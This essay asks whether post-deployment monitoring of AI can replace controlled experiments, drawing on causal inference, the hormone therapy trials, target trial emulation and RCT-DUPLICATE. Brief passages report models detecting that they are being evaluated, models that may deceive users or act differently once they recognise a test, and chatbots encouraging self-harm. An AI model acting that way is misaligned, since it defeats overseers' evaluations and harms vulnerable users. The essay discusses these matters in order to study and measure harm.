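# Can monitoring AI after deployment replace controlled safety experiments?

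## What monitoring shows and what an experiment shows

Evidence about the harms of an AI system comes from observational monitoring and controlled experiments. Observational monitoring means watching what happens after release without controlling who uses the system. People report incidents, companies keep logs, and public agencies publish figures on illness, accidents and jobs. In a controlled experiment, an investigator sets each participant's exposure to the system. If the investigator does this by chance, such as by tossing a coin, the experiment is a randomized trial. Medical researchers have long asked whether observation can replace experiments. In one case, trials overturned the belief, based on years of observing patients, that hormone therapy protects older women's hearts.

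Many harms from AI appear only in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, points out that developers mostly test their systems in controlled settings before release, and that those settings leave out the variety of what real users do. A model may also answer the same input differently on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of two AI systems interacting, with consequences that no test of either one would reveal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, understanding the risk of a system in practice "requires examining real deployments".

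Trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of a trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The investigators gave 153 novices eight weeks of tasks, and the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to the account, a shortage of people able to run such studies was a bigger problem than the money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran, and AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Some trials would also be unethical. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot encourages self-harm cannot assign teenagers to use it for a year to find out.

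### Noticing, attributing, measuring

Much of the confusion about what monitoring can do comes from conflating three tasks: noticing a harm, attributing it to a cause, and measuring its size. Suppose psychiatrists begin to see patients in distress after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. This cluster is a signal, an excess of cases large enough to call for investigation. To attribute the distress to the chatbot, the psychiatrists would have to show that at least some of these patients would have stayed well without it. To measure the harm, they would need the number of cases per thousand users above the background rate, which is how often distress occurs in people who do not use the chatbot.

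Incident reports can be good enough for noticing failures but nearly useless for comparing systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They note that even an accurate count of failures may give no estimate of how risky one system is relative to another, because a system with more users has more occasions to fail.

Incident counts can rise even while the harm per use falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that raw counts mix up people's willingness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. By their estimate, the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million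 of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third.

The estimate is rough. It applies the percentages OpenAI published for its own products to every other chatbot, and the calculation gave only a 59% weight to the conclusion that harm per use had fallen as use grew. The estimate also counts bad replies, and even a more accurate count would not show whether those replies caused anyone to be worse off than they would otherwise have been.

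A lack of reported harm is just as hard to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI in robots and other physical machines, lists limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance as reasons why no harm might appear. Harm can also go unreported when it affects thousands of people a little at a time, because there may be no single event to report. Rao and colleagues found this problem in the literature on incident databases. For harms too diffuse or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommended surveys and data from the companies.

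### The comparison nobody can observe

Attributing distress to chatbot use requires a definition of "cause", and statisticians usually define it using potential outcomes. Each person has two. Y(1) is 1 if the person would become distressed as a heavy user of the chatbot and 0 if not, and Y(0) records the same thing for that person as a non-user or light user. The effect of heavy use on this person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two situations occurs for each person, and what would have happened in the other is called the counterfactual. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* gives the example of a measure meant to reduce hospital readmissions, which a hospital either implements or does not. Since nobody can see both outcomes for one patient, investigators work with averages over groups.

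Now compare users with non-users, as a monitor would. The monitor sees the average of Y(1) among users and the average of Y(0) among non-users. Write E for an average, D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users. The observed difference is

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0].

The missing quantity is E[Y(0) | D = 1], the distress that users would have had without the chatbot. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the difference into two parts:

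observed difference = { E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }.

The part in the first pair of braces is the effect of the chatbot on the people who use it. The rest is the gap between users and non-users that would have existed anyway. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this gap selection bias, and notes that without randomization it can be arbitrarily large for outcomes that have no upper limit. More data do not shrink it, so a company with a billion users can measure the sum of the two parts very precisely without knowing how much each contributes.

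A hypothetical example shows how misleading the sum can be. Of 1,000 people, 200 have a 40% risk of distress and 800 have a 10% risk. Half of the higher-risk group and one in eight of the lower-risk group use a chatbot heavily, but it has no effect on anyone.

| | Heavy users | Distressed | Everyone else | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lower-risk people | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
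| Total | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 110 (13.75%) |

Heavy users are almost twice as likely to be distressed, but the whole gap of 11.25 percentage points is selection bias, because vulnerable people turn to the chatbot more often. Their prior vulnerability confounds the comparison, since it would affect distress even if the chatbot did not exist. A monitor who had recorded that vulnerability could compare heavy users with other users who were equally vulnerable, and would find the same rate of distress in both groups, 40% among vulnerable people and 10% among everyone else. This adjustment works only for factors that were recorded, and usage logs seldom contain a psychiatric history.

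Selection can also hide a harm. If all 200 heavy users in the same population came from the lower-risk group, and the chatbot raised their risk from 10% to 15%, it would still look mildly protective, because everyone else, including all the vulnerable people, would have a rate of 17.5%.

### What random assignment does

Suppose instead that an investigator picks the 200 heavy users at random. On average, 40 of them will be higher-risk and 160 lower-risk, the same mixture as in the population. If the chatbot has no effect, the expected rate of distress is 16% in both groups. Selection does not depend on who would have been distressed anyway, so E[Y(0)] is the same for both groups and there is no selection bias. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) states the theorem that if assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, the difference between the groups equals the average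 effect of the treatment. The main advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know what the confounders are.

Randomization balances groups only on average over many trials, so any single trial may be lopsided. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright give this warning, and *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* repeats it for small trials in particular. If 200 people were randomly assigned to one group and 800 to the other, the gap would be within about six points of zero in 19 draws out of 20. That is a wide margin, but statisticians can calculate it in advance and reduce it by recruiting more people, whereas they can do neither for the bias from a confounder that nobody recorded.

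The guarantee also applies only at the moment of assignment. If participants ignore the protocol, or the most distressed drop out of one group, selection bias returns. AI trials are unusually vulnerable to this. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasted them with drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. In an AI trial, participants told to work without AI can still reach it through a browser.

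### The methods in use

Stein and Dunlop sorted the information available after release by whether it covers who uses AI, how they use it, or which harms follow. To study cause, it is more useful to sort methods by who controls the exposure.

| Method | What it records | Who sets the exposure | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed and chose to report | Users and firms | No |
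| Usage logs | What people and the system did inside the product | Users and firms | No |
| Outcome statistics | Illness, crashes or employment in a population | Users and firms | No |
| A/B test | Behaviour of users on two versions of a product | The company | Yes |
| Trial with and without AI | Performance or well-being of recruited participants | The investigator | Yes |
| Staged test of a model | What the model does in a constructed situation | The investigator | Usually not |

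Each form of monitoring has different gaps. Incident databases rely on news coverage, as participants in NIST's workshops complained. Logs can record nearly everything that happens inside a product but nothing that happens to the user afterwards. Outcome statistics may cover a whole country without recording who used AI.

The experiments differ mainly in what they compare against. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its product. If both versions are chatbots, the test can measure the difference between them, but not how users would have fared without a chatbot. A trial that gives AI to some participants and withholds it from others comes closer to measuring that, though the control group always has some technology, such as a search engine or an older coding assistant, and the measured effect is relative to that technology.

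In a staged test, the model itself is the subject of the experiment. The investigator builds a situation, such as one in which the model could gain by deceiving its user, then changes a detail and runs it again. This is a controlled experiment, but it doesn't require randomly assigning people to conditions, because the investigator can run copies of the same model under both conditions. This is about as close as possible to observing both potential outcomes. The comparison still takes many repetitions because the model's answers vary from run to run, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

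### Valid, but for whom?

A study has internal validity if its design and conduct rule out bias, so that the difference it finds is due to the treatment in the people studied. It has external validity if the result also holds for some definable group outside the study. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, called the lack of external validity the most frequent criticism that clinicians make of trials. A trial may be free of bias and still be, in the words of *Making trials matter*, "of no relevance beyond the immediate setting".

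This is because random assignment is not random sampling. Random assignment only determines which participants get the treatment. For the participants to represent a population, the investigator would have to draw them from it at random, which *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* describes as virtually impossible in a clinical trial. AI researchers also recruit whom they can. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had studied legal work with law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Studies of misuse cannot recruit actual malicious actors. In the chatbot example, a trial that excluded the 200 higher-risk people for their own safety could be flawless and still miss a harm that affects only them.

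Size is a further difficulty. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. Split 110 people evenly, give both halves a 16% risk of distress, and chance alone will often produce gaps of ten points, with a margin of about 14 points either way. A trial of that size could not reliably detect a real effect as large as the spurious one in the table above. (Many of the actual studies measured performance on tasks, where smaller samples can suffice; rare harms are much more demanding.)

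An experiment may also be too short to show some effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, gives the example of a one-hour coding experiment that cannot show whether workers come to depend on the AI and lose ability when it is taken away. But during a longer trial, the provider may update the model without telling anyone. One of the interviewed experts had seen the same model begin to refuse requests it used to accept. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the product being tested has changed during the trial.

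The guidelines nonetheless state firmly that people who choose to adopt AI differ from those who do not, and they call random assignment "the only credible method" for estimating the effect of making AI available. They also recommend a stricter standard of statistical evidence than most fields use, with a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims, which would require larger trials than most the field has run. However, the guidelines do not cover observational studies, so they do not assess when good monitoring might be enough, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. When a trial is infeasible, they recommend the strongest available substitute, with its assumptions stated openly.

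According to *Synthesized Difference in Differences* (2021), trials remove confounding but select who takes part, while observational data avoid that selection but are confounded. This description fits records that cover everyone, such as a national health register, but incident reports and a single company's logs are both confounded and selective.

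## Hormone therapy: an observational finding reversed by trials

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that women's bodies stop making at menopause. It relieves hot flushes and slows bone loss. Women who still have a uterus usually take it with a second hormone, a progestin. In the United States, prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992 (Suissa, 2012, *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*). Part of the appeal was that researchers had reported from observational studies that the therapy also reduced coronary heart disease, the narrowing of the arteries that causes heart attacks.

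A 1998 meta-analysis of those studies gave a relative risk of coronary disease of 0.70 for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 for women taking the combination, so users seemed to develop the disease about a third less often than non-users. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.53 to 0.84, were well below 1, the value for no difference, but they accounted only for chance, not for existing differences between women who took hormones and women who didn't.

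The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested this belief. Between 1993 and 1998, its investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily combined tablet or a placebo, and 10,739 women without a uterus to oestrogen alone or a placebo (*Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*). They stopped the combined trial early, in 2002, because breast cancer had increased and the risks outweighed the benefits. The rate of coronary disease in the hormone group was 1.29 times the rate in the placebo group (hazard ratio; confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

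A later analysis lowered this to 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), with 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01) in the first year. These figures come from *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* by Prentice, who was a WHI investigator. Over the whole trial, the evidence that the combination harms the heart is borderline, but the evidence against a one-third reduction in risk is strong. The oestrogen-only trial, which ended in 2004 after an increase in strokes, found neither the supposed benefit nor a harm for coronary disease, with a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.79 to 1.15).

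Observational studies had correctly predicted the direction of some effects. Earlier studies had linked the combination to 50–100% more breast cancer, and the trial found a smaller increase of 24%. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, and both kinds showed more blood clots in the veins, with a pooled relative risk of 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies. Only the observational studies showed fewer heart attacks.

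### Why the studies disagreed

One proposed cause is that healthier women chose the therapy. For example, in the Swedish data used in *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), women who started hormones had more education than those who did not, and fewer of them took diabetes drugs (5.8% against 7.8%). But more of them took drugs for high blood pressure, so they were not healthier in every respect.

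The WHI investigators could examine this explanation unusually well because they also followed women from the same population who made their own choices about hormones, and collected much the same data on them as on the trial participants. After adjustment for the recorded confounders, hormone use still looked much safer in this group than in the trial. The coronary results became similar only when Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, also accounted for how long ago each woman had started hormones.

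Time since starting matters because a study of current users leaves out women who had heart attacks soon after they started. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 do not, and 100 women in each group have fragile arteries. In the first year, 25 of the fragile starters and 10 of the fragile non-starters have a heart attack, as do nine of the 900 other women in each group. The starters have 34 heart attacks and the non-starters 19, a ratio of 1.8, which is close to the trial's first-year figure. If hormones have no effect after that, and a researcher starts following the remaining women at the beginning of the second year, 75 of the starters and 90 of the non-starters are fragile. With an annual risk of 10% for fragile women and 1% for the rest, the starters' heart attack rate in the second year is 7% lower, so the researcher misses all the harm and finds a benefit that does not exist.

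Epidemiologists call this the depletion of susceptibles. In the example, it produces a much smaller false benefit than the one-third reduction in the meta-analysis, so it is unlikely to have been the only problem. The Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort that did much to establish the belief, had a related weakness. Its researchers asked about hormone use every two years. According to Prentice's reconstruction of their method, they classed each woman by her latest answer. A nurse who started hormones after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next would have counted as a non-user.

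Some studies made a cruder error, immortal time bias. Immortal time is a period of follow-up in which members of one group could not have had the outcome because of how the investigators defined the groups. Suissa describes a study of 1,098 women who had heart bypass surgery, in which hormone users had 62% lower mortality. The researchers counted 92 women as users, but 50 of them started hormones during the follow-up. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 counted as a user for the ten years in between. If she had died in those years, she would never have started hormones and would have counted as a non-user.

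Suissa uses rounded figures from a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease to show how large the bias can be. The users had 1,000 deaths in 9,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and the non-users had 1,400 deaths in 9,000, a rate ratio of 0.71. He assumes that 1,500 of the users' person-years came before their first prescription. Moving those years to the non-users gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. Both rates are then 13.3 deaths per 100 person-years, so the apparent benefit disappears. He finds the same error in four hormone studies, but the Nurses' Health Study is not among them, so immortal time explains only part of the literature.

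A third explanation is that the studies enrolled different women. Most women in the observational studies had started hormones around menopause, whereas 67% of the WHI participants were over 60. If the treatment is safer for the heart soon after menopause than ten years later, the trial's results could be unbiased but still apply poorly to a woman of 51, which would be a failure of external validity.

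### Writing down the trial first

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, describe a procedure that prevents several of these errors. The investigator first writes down the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it with observational data. The idea of imitating an experiment dates from the mid-twentieth century, according to *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial*, and Robins extended it in 1986 to treatments that vary over time. Hernán and Robins use a trial of combined hormone therapy and breast cancer as their example.

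The protocol begins with eligibility. Their trial would admit women within five years of menopause who have never had cancer and have not used hormones for two years. The investigator applies the same criteria to the database, using only what was known about each woman at the start. Requiring two years without hormones makes this a new-user design, in which every woman in the treated group is just starting hormones, so the analysis includes heart attacks that occur soon after starting. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* that this design reduces the sample size, since most people who take an established drug started it long ago.

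The investigator next specifies the treatment strategies. In the example, one strategy is to start the combination and stay on it unless a serious illness such as a heart attack or cancer develops, and the other is to take no hormones. "Current user" and "never user" cannot be strategies, because no trial could assign women to them. The strategies also cannot include a placebo, because doctors do not prescribe placebos in ordinary care. The target therefore has to be a trial in which patients and doctors know who is taking what.

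A trial would then assign women to the strategies at random, whereas the emulation has to adjust for every confounder, often by weighting. If one in ten women with a certain age, education and medical history starts hormones, each starter is counted as ten women and each non-starter as one and a ninth, so that each group represents all the women with those characteristics. The adjustment can cover only confounders recorded in the database.

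Time zero is when follow-up begins, and it should also be when a woman meets the eligibility criteria and enters a treatment group. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies*, illustrate this with a two-dose vaccine. If researchers follow people from the first dose but group them by whether they received the second, they create immortal time. If they group people at the first dose but start follow-up at the second, they leave out everyone who fell ill in between or never came back. *Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data* reports concerns of this kind in 25 of 77 published studies, and in 19 of them eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up definitely did not coincide.

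For women who never start hormones, time zero is less obvious. A woman might meet the criteria in every month of the five years after her menopause. The investigator can pick one of those months as time zero, or emulate a new trial every month and include her in each one she qualifies for. The second option uses more of the data, but the investigator must then account for the same woman appearing many times.

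Follow-up runs from time zero until a diagnosis of breast cancer (the outcome), death, loss of contact or the five-year mark, whichever comes first. This outcome is hard to imitate because a doctor who knows that a patient takes hormones may look harder for a tumour, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if the drug had no effect. Deaths recorded in an independent register do not have this problem.

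The protocol must also state which comparison the investigator wants to make. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It keeps the balance that random assignment created, but if many women stop taking their tablets, it understates the tablets' effect. A per-protocol analysis estimates the effect of following the strategy, which requires adjusting for the reasons people stop, even in a real trial. The closest observational equivalent of an intention-to-treat analysis compares women who start hormone therapy with women who don't, and ignores later changes in treatment.

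Understating an effect is a particular problem when the effect is a harm, and in 2008 Hernán and several co-authors argued that intention-to-treat analyses could be inappropriate for studying safety. Prentice replied that only the intention-to-treat comparison in a real trial guarantees that the groups were comparable at the start. He is right about that, but a harmful drug can still look nearly safe in such an analysis if half the participants stop taking it. It makes sense to report both the intention-to-treat result and an estimate that accounts for whether participants kept taking the drug.

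The last part is the analysis plan. The investigator should fix it in advance and include checks for hidden confounding. One check is a negative control, an outcome that hormones cannot plausibly affect, such as pneumonia. If hormone users also had less pneumonia, the groups probably differed in their general health. Another check is to emulate the reverse trial, in which current users either stop or continue. If both starting and stopping appeared to lower the risk, at least one comparison would be wrong.

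### The Nurses' Health Study as a series of trials

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) applied this approach to the Nurses' Health Study. They selected 34,575 women who resembled the WHI participants and treated each two-year interval between questionnaires as the start of a new trial. In each trial they followed two groups of eligible women, those who had started combined therapy and those who had not. One woman could enter up to eight trials. To estimate when each woman started therapy, they used the questionnaires more fully than earlier researchers had.

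In the intention-to-treat analysis, the hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) over the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the entire follow-up. Adjusting for women who later stopped or started therapy gave ratios of 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) and 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49). The large benefit was gone, and there were signs of early harm, as in the trial. The analysis used no new data from the nurses, so this change came from a better design.

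Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement with the WHI. An early harm that fades has less weight when the hazard ratio is averaged over a longer follow-up. The evidence on time since menopause is weaker. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women who started therapy within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the others, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Prentice saw no such pattern in the WHI trial. Johansson and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 1.27 for trial participants in their fifties, based on only 37 cases.

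For coronary disease, then, design errors account for most of the reversal, leaving little for unmeasured confounding to explain. For stroke, however, hormones still looked safer in the WHI observational group than in the trial, even after the investigators adjusted for confounders and time since starting hormones. The observational hazard ratio for stroke was about 0.7 times the trial's, compared with about 0.9 times for coronary disease. Prentice attributes the gap for stroke to some remaining bias.

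The reanalysis also came six years after the trial, so the researchers already knew what answer a good method should give. Without the trial, nobody could have judged how well the adjustment had worked. The reanalysis alone would not have established the early harm, because the confidence interval for the first two years included 1. Suissa thinks that if the earlier observational studies had avoided time-related biases, investigators would probably never have run the trials. Prentice doubts that anyone would have found the early coronary harm, or the more lasting increases in stroke and dementia, without the trials, and the stroke results support Prentice's view.

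### Newer drugs and new warnings

Trials cannot cover every version of a treatment. The tablet tested in the combined WHI trial has not been used in Sweden since 2005, and Johansson and colleagues emulated a target trial of its successors. They used national registers covering 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 and began a new emulated trial every month from July 2007 to December 2018. A single month would have provided too little data, since the first had only 331 women starting hormones and eight cardiovascular events. Together, the 138 trials included 77,512 women who started hormones.

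In the Swedish study, women who started a continuous oral combination had a hazard ratio over two years of 1.21 (1.00 to 1.46) for ischaemic (coronary) heart disease and 1.61 (1.35 to 1.92) for clots in the veins. Nearly half of all women who started treatment stopped within a year. In the per-protocol analysis, the hazard ratios rose to 1.27 for heart disease and 1.84 for clots. Women who started hormone patches had no detectable increase in heart disease, but those who used patches with a progestin had more clots.

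The registers contained no information on smoking or body mass index, so Johansson and colleagues used education and place of residence as rough substitutes. A modest difference in smoking could have produced the whole excess of heart disease, or hidden a larger excess. The clot estimates are more reliable because they are further from 1 and the WHI trial also showed an increase.

Regulators have been changing their advice too. In 2003, after the WHI results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put boxed warnings, its most severe kind, on menopausal hormone products (Dopico, *The HRT Boomerang*, 2026). On 30 October 2026 the FDA approved new labels for three more oestradiol patches. The boxed warning no longer mentions cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or dementia, though warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the label (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises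 Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026). Reiss reports that the agency made the decision without convening an advisory committee or presenting evidence (*The Rush on Menopause Patches*, ynet, 2026).

The WHI tested tablets, so its results do not settle the question for patches. The Swedish findings on heart disease are compatible with a milder warning, but they come from an observational study without data on smoking, and they do not address breast cancer or dementia.

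### How much an emulation can promise

Hubbard and colleagues accept that the method improves the design of observational studies but warn that it is "not a panacea". Unrecorded confounders can still bias the results, as can missing data and patients who move to another health system. Researchers also seldom register observational studies in advance, which leaves them free to try several analyses and publish the most striking. Hubbard and colleagues want researchers to fix a protocol before analysing the data and to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

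Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), leading defenders of target trial emulation, state in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* that the method solves problems caused by incorrect design but not those caused by limited data. They recommend it for questions that trials have left open.

The disagreement is partly about the word "emulation". Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word suggests observational data can come closer to a trial than they can, and that its caveats get lost when results reach clinical guidelines. He prefers "approximation", which would err towards caution. He also notes that even when confounders are recorded, the records may be poor. In one New York hospital's files, smoking status was unknown for 36.4% of patients, and 54.5% had implausible changes, such as from current smoker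 to never having smoked. Vart also cites systematic comparisons of emulations with completed trials, which show mixed agreement.

There is also a substantive dispute about how an emulation must differ from its target trial. According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, the only unavoidable difference between an explicit emulation and its target trial is how people come to be treated. Vart adds the lack of blinding and the difficulty of finding a time zero for patients whose doctors keep postponing treatment. The lack of blinding matters if the target trial is blinded, which someone who wants to know the effect of the drug itself would prefer. The problem of postponed treatment is harder to solve by choosing a different target trial, because some of these patients are too frail for the drug and would make the untreated group look sicker.

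In September 2025, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist, in *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial*. Under the checklist, researchers should identify their study as an observational emulation of a trial, show how they matched each part of the trial protocol to their data, and report how far the result depends on their assumptions. A study can satisfy all 21 items and still be badly confounded, but readers can more easily see where.

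### A target trial for AI companions

Researchers have begun to use the method for social questions. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) concerns an exposure that nobody could ethically or practically assign. Starting to use an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance, raises similar difficulties. A target trial might look like this:

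| Part of the protocol | Specification | Could one company's logs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who have used no AI companion for a year | Partly. Logs show past use of this product, but not of rival products, and omit people who never signed up |
| Strategies | Start using a companion at least weekly for a year, or use none | Partly. Logs show use of this product only |
| Assignment | By chance; in the emulation, adjustment for loneliness, past mental illness, recent bereavement or break-up, age and income | No |
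| Time zero | Day of assignment; in the emulation, the first conversation, or the same date for a comparable non-starter | For starters only |
| Follow-up | One year, including people who quit | No. The record ends when a user leaves |
| Outcome | Loneliness score after a year; treatment for depression or self-harm | No |
| Contrast | Starting against not starting; sustained use against none | Partly. Logs show who kept using this product |
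| Analysis | Difference in average loneliness and in the risk of treatment, with weights for confounders and dropout | No. Logs lack the confounders and the outcomes |

Researchers could fill many of these gaps by recruiting a large survey panel before its members start using companions and asking permission to link their answers to usage logs and medical records. They could also use what Her and colleagues call an active comparator, another treatment that people choose for similar reasons. For example, they might compare people who start using a companion with people who join an online game or a dating site, since loneliness may draw people to all three. That would reduce confounding, but it would change the question to whether companions are worse than the alternative.

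The timing of the surveys would matter as much as their questions. Someone may download a companion chatbot in the week after a break-up, when loneliness is at its peak and likely to ease anyway. An annual survey would record this person as not lonely before starting, and researchers could mistake the effects of the break-up for those of the chatbot. If the next survey came many months later, natural recovery from the break-up could hide real harm from the chatbot.

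## Thirty-two drug trials repeated in insurance records

Hormone therapy is a famous case because the observational studies went wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often such studies go wrong. RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project, is a better guide. Its investigators imitated 32 randomized drug trials using insurance claims, the records of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that American health insurers keep to pay bills. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the project and its results.

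The investigators used target trial emulation, with a real trial as each target. They defined each trial's eligibility rules, treatments, outcome and follow-up using the data in the insurance claims. They checked that the databases held enough patients and that they could balance the recorded confounders, then registered a full protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments. Registering it first stopped them from trying several analyses and keeping the one that matched the trial. However, 30 of the 32 trials had already finished when the investigators began.

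The investigators compared people just starting one drug with people just starting another, and tried to balance the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would receive the first drug rather than the second. They then paired patients on different drugs who had almost the same score. For the ten trials that had used a placebo, they replaced the placebo group with patients starting another drug they expected to have no effect on the outcome.

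One of their tests of agreement divides the gap between the two results by its standard error:

z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(s²_trial + s²_database).

Here θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and s is its standard error. If both studies estimated the same effect without bias, z would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 for 95% of pairs.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | Other 16 |
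|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| z between −1.96 and 1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The first two correlations are 0.80 and 0.94 in slides that Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) presented at the *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. They do not explain the change in the slides, and the journal does not appear to have published a correction. The difference is very small compared with the uncertainty in the original figure, because leaving out one or two outlying trials changed the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86.

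On average, the trials and the emulations gave nearly the same answer, with a mean difference of 0.01 in the logarithm of the effect. Individual pairs agreed much less closely. The limits expected to contain 95% of the differences ran from −0.38 to 0.39, so if a trial found a hazard ratio of 1, its emulation could easily have given anything from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of that spread is due to chance, because the trials are imprecise too. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combines 29 earlier reviews, reports the same pattern on a larger scale, with no significant difference on average but extreme differences in 43.2% of comparisons.

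### One success and two failures

The LEADER trial compared liraglutide, a diabetes drug, with a placebo and found a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) for a combined outcome of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. In the insurance claims, the hazard ratio for people starting liraglutide was 0.57 before matching, an apparent reduction of 43%, and 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87) after matching. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore selection bias, and the claims contained enough information to remove most of that bias. The emulation succeeded even though the claims did not record causes of death, so it had to include deaths from any cause.

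The IMPACT trial compared a three-drug inhaler with a two-drug inhaler in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients on three drugs had fewer flare-ups, with a ratio of 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90). The emulation gave a ratio of 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23), so a doctor relying on it would have concluded that the third drug did harm. The difference between the two results had a z value of −5.46, which is far too large for chance to explain.

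A major reason is that the two studies measured different things. Trial participants had to stop their usual inhalers when they were randomized, and 38% had been taking three drugs until then, according to Wang and Schneeweiss's slides. Those who then received the two-drug inhaler lost a drug that may have been helping them, and stopping a drug this way can cause flare-ups. The trial's result therefore combined the benefit of taking a third drug with the harm of losing one. The insurance claims could not reproduce this because doctors do not normally withdraw treatment this way.

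Confounding may also have contributed, because doctors tend to add a third drug when a patient is getting worse. The ratio was 1.22 before matching, and matching moved it only slightly towards the trial's result. Wang and Schneeweiss warn that such causes are hard to separate.

Confounding is a more obvious possible explanation for the mismatch between SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial, and its emulation. The trial found no effect on cardiovascular disease (1.00), but the emulation showed a benefit (0.81). The investigators had used a much cheaper, older class of drugs in place of the placebo, and people who get expensive new drugs tend to be better off. Claims contain little information about income or education, so the investigators expected some bias.

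### Which emulations counted as close

Wang and Schneeweiss devised their definition of a close emulation after meeting these difficulties. The comparison drug and the outcome had to match the trial's reasonably well. The trial also could not have selected patients who had already responded to one of the treatments, made participants stop their usual therapy on entry, tested a drug whose effect took a long time to appear, or started treatment in hospital, where claims do not record drugs.

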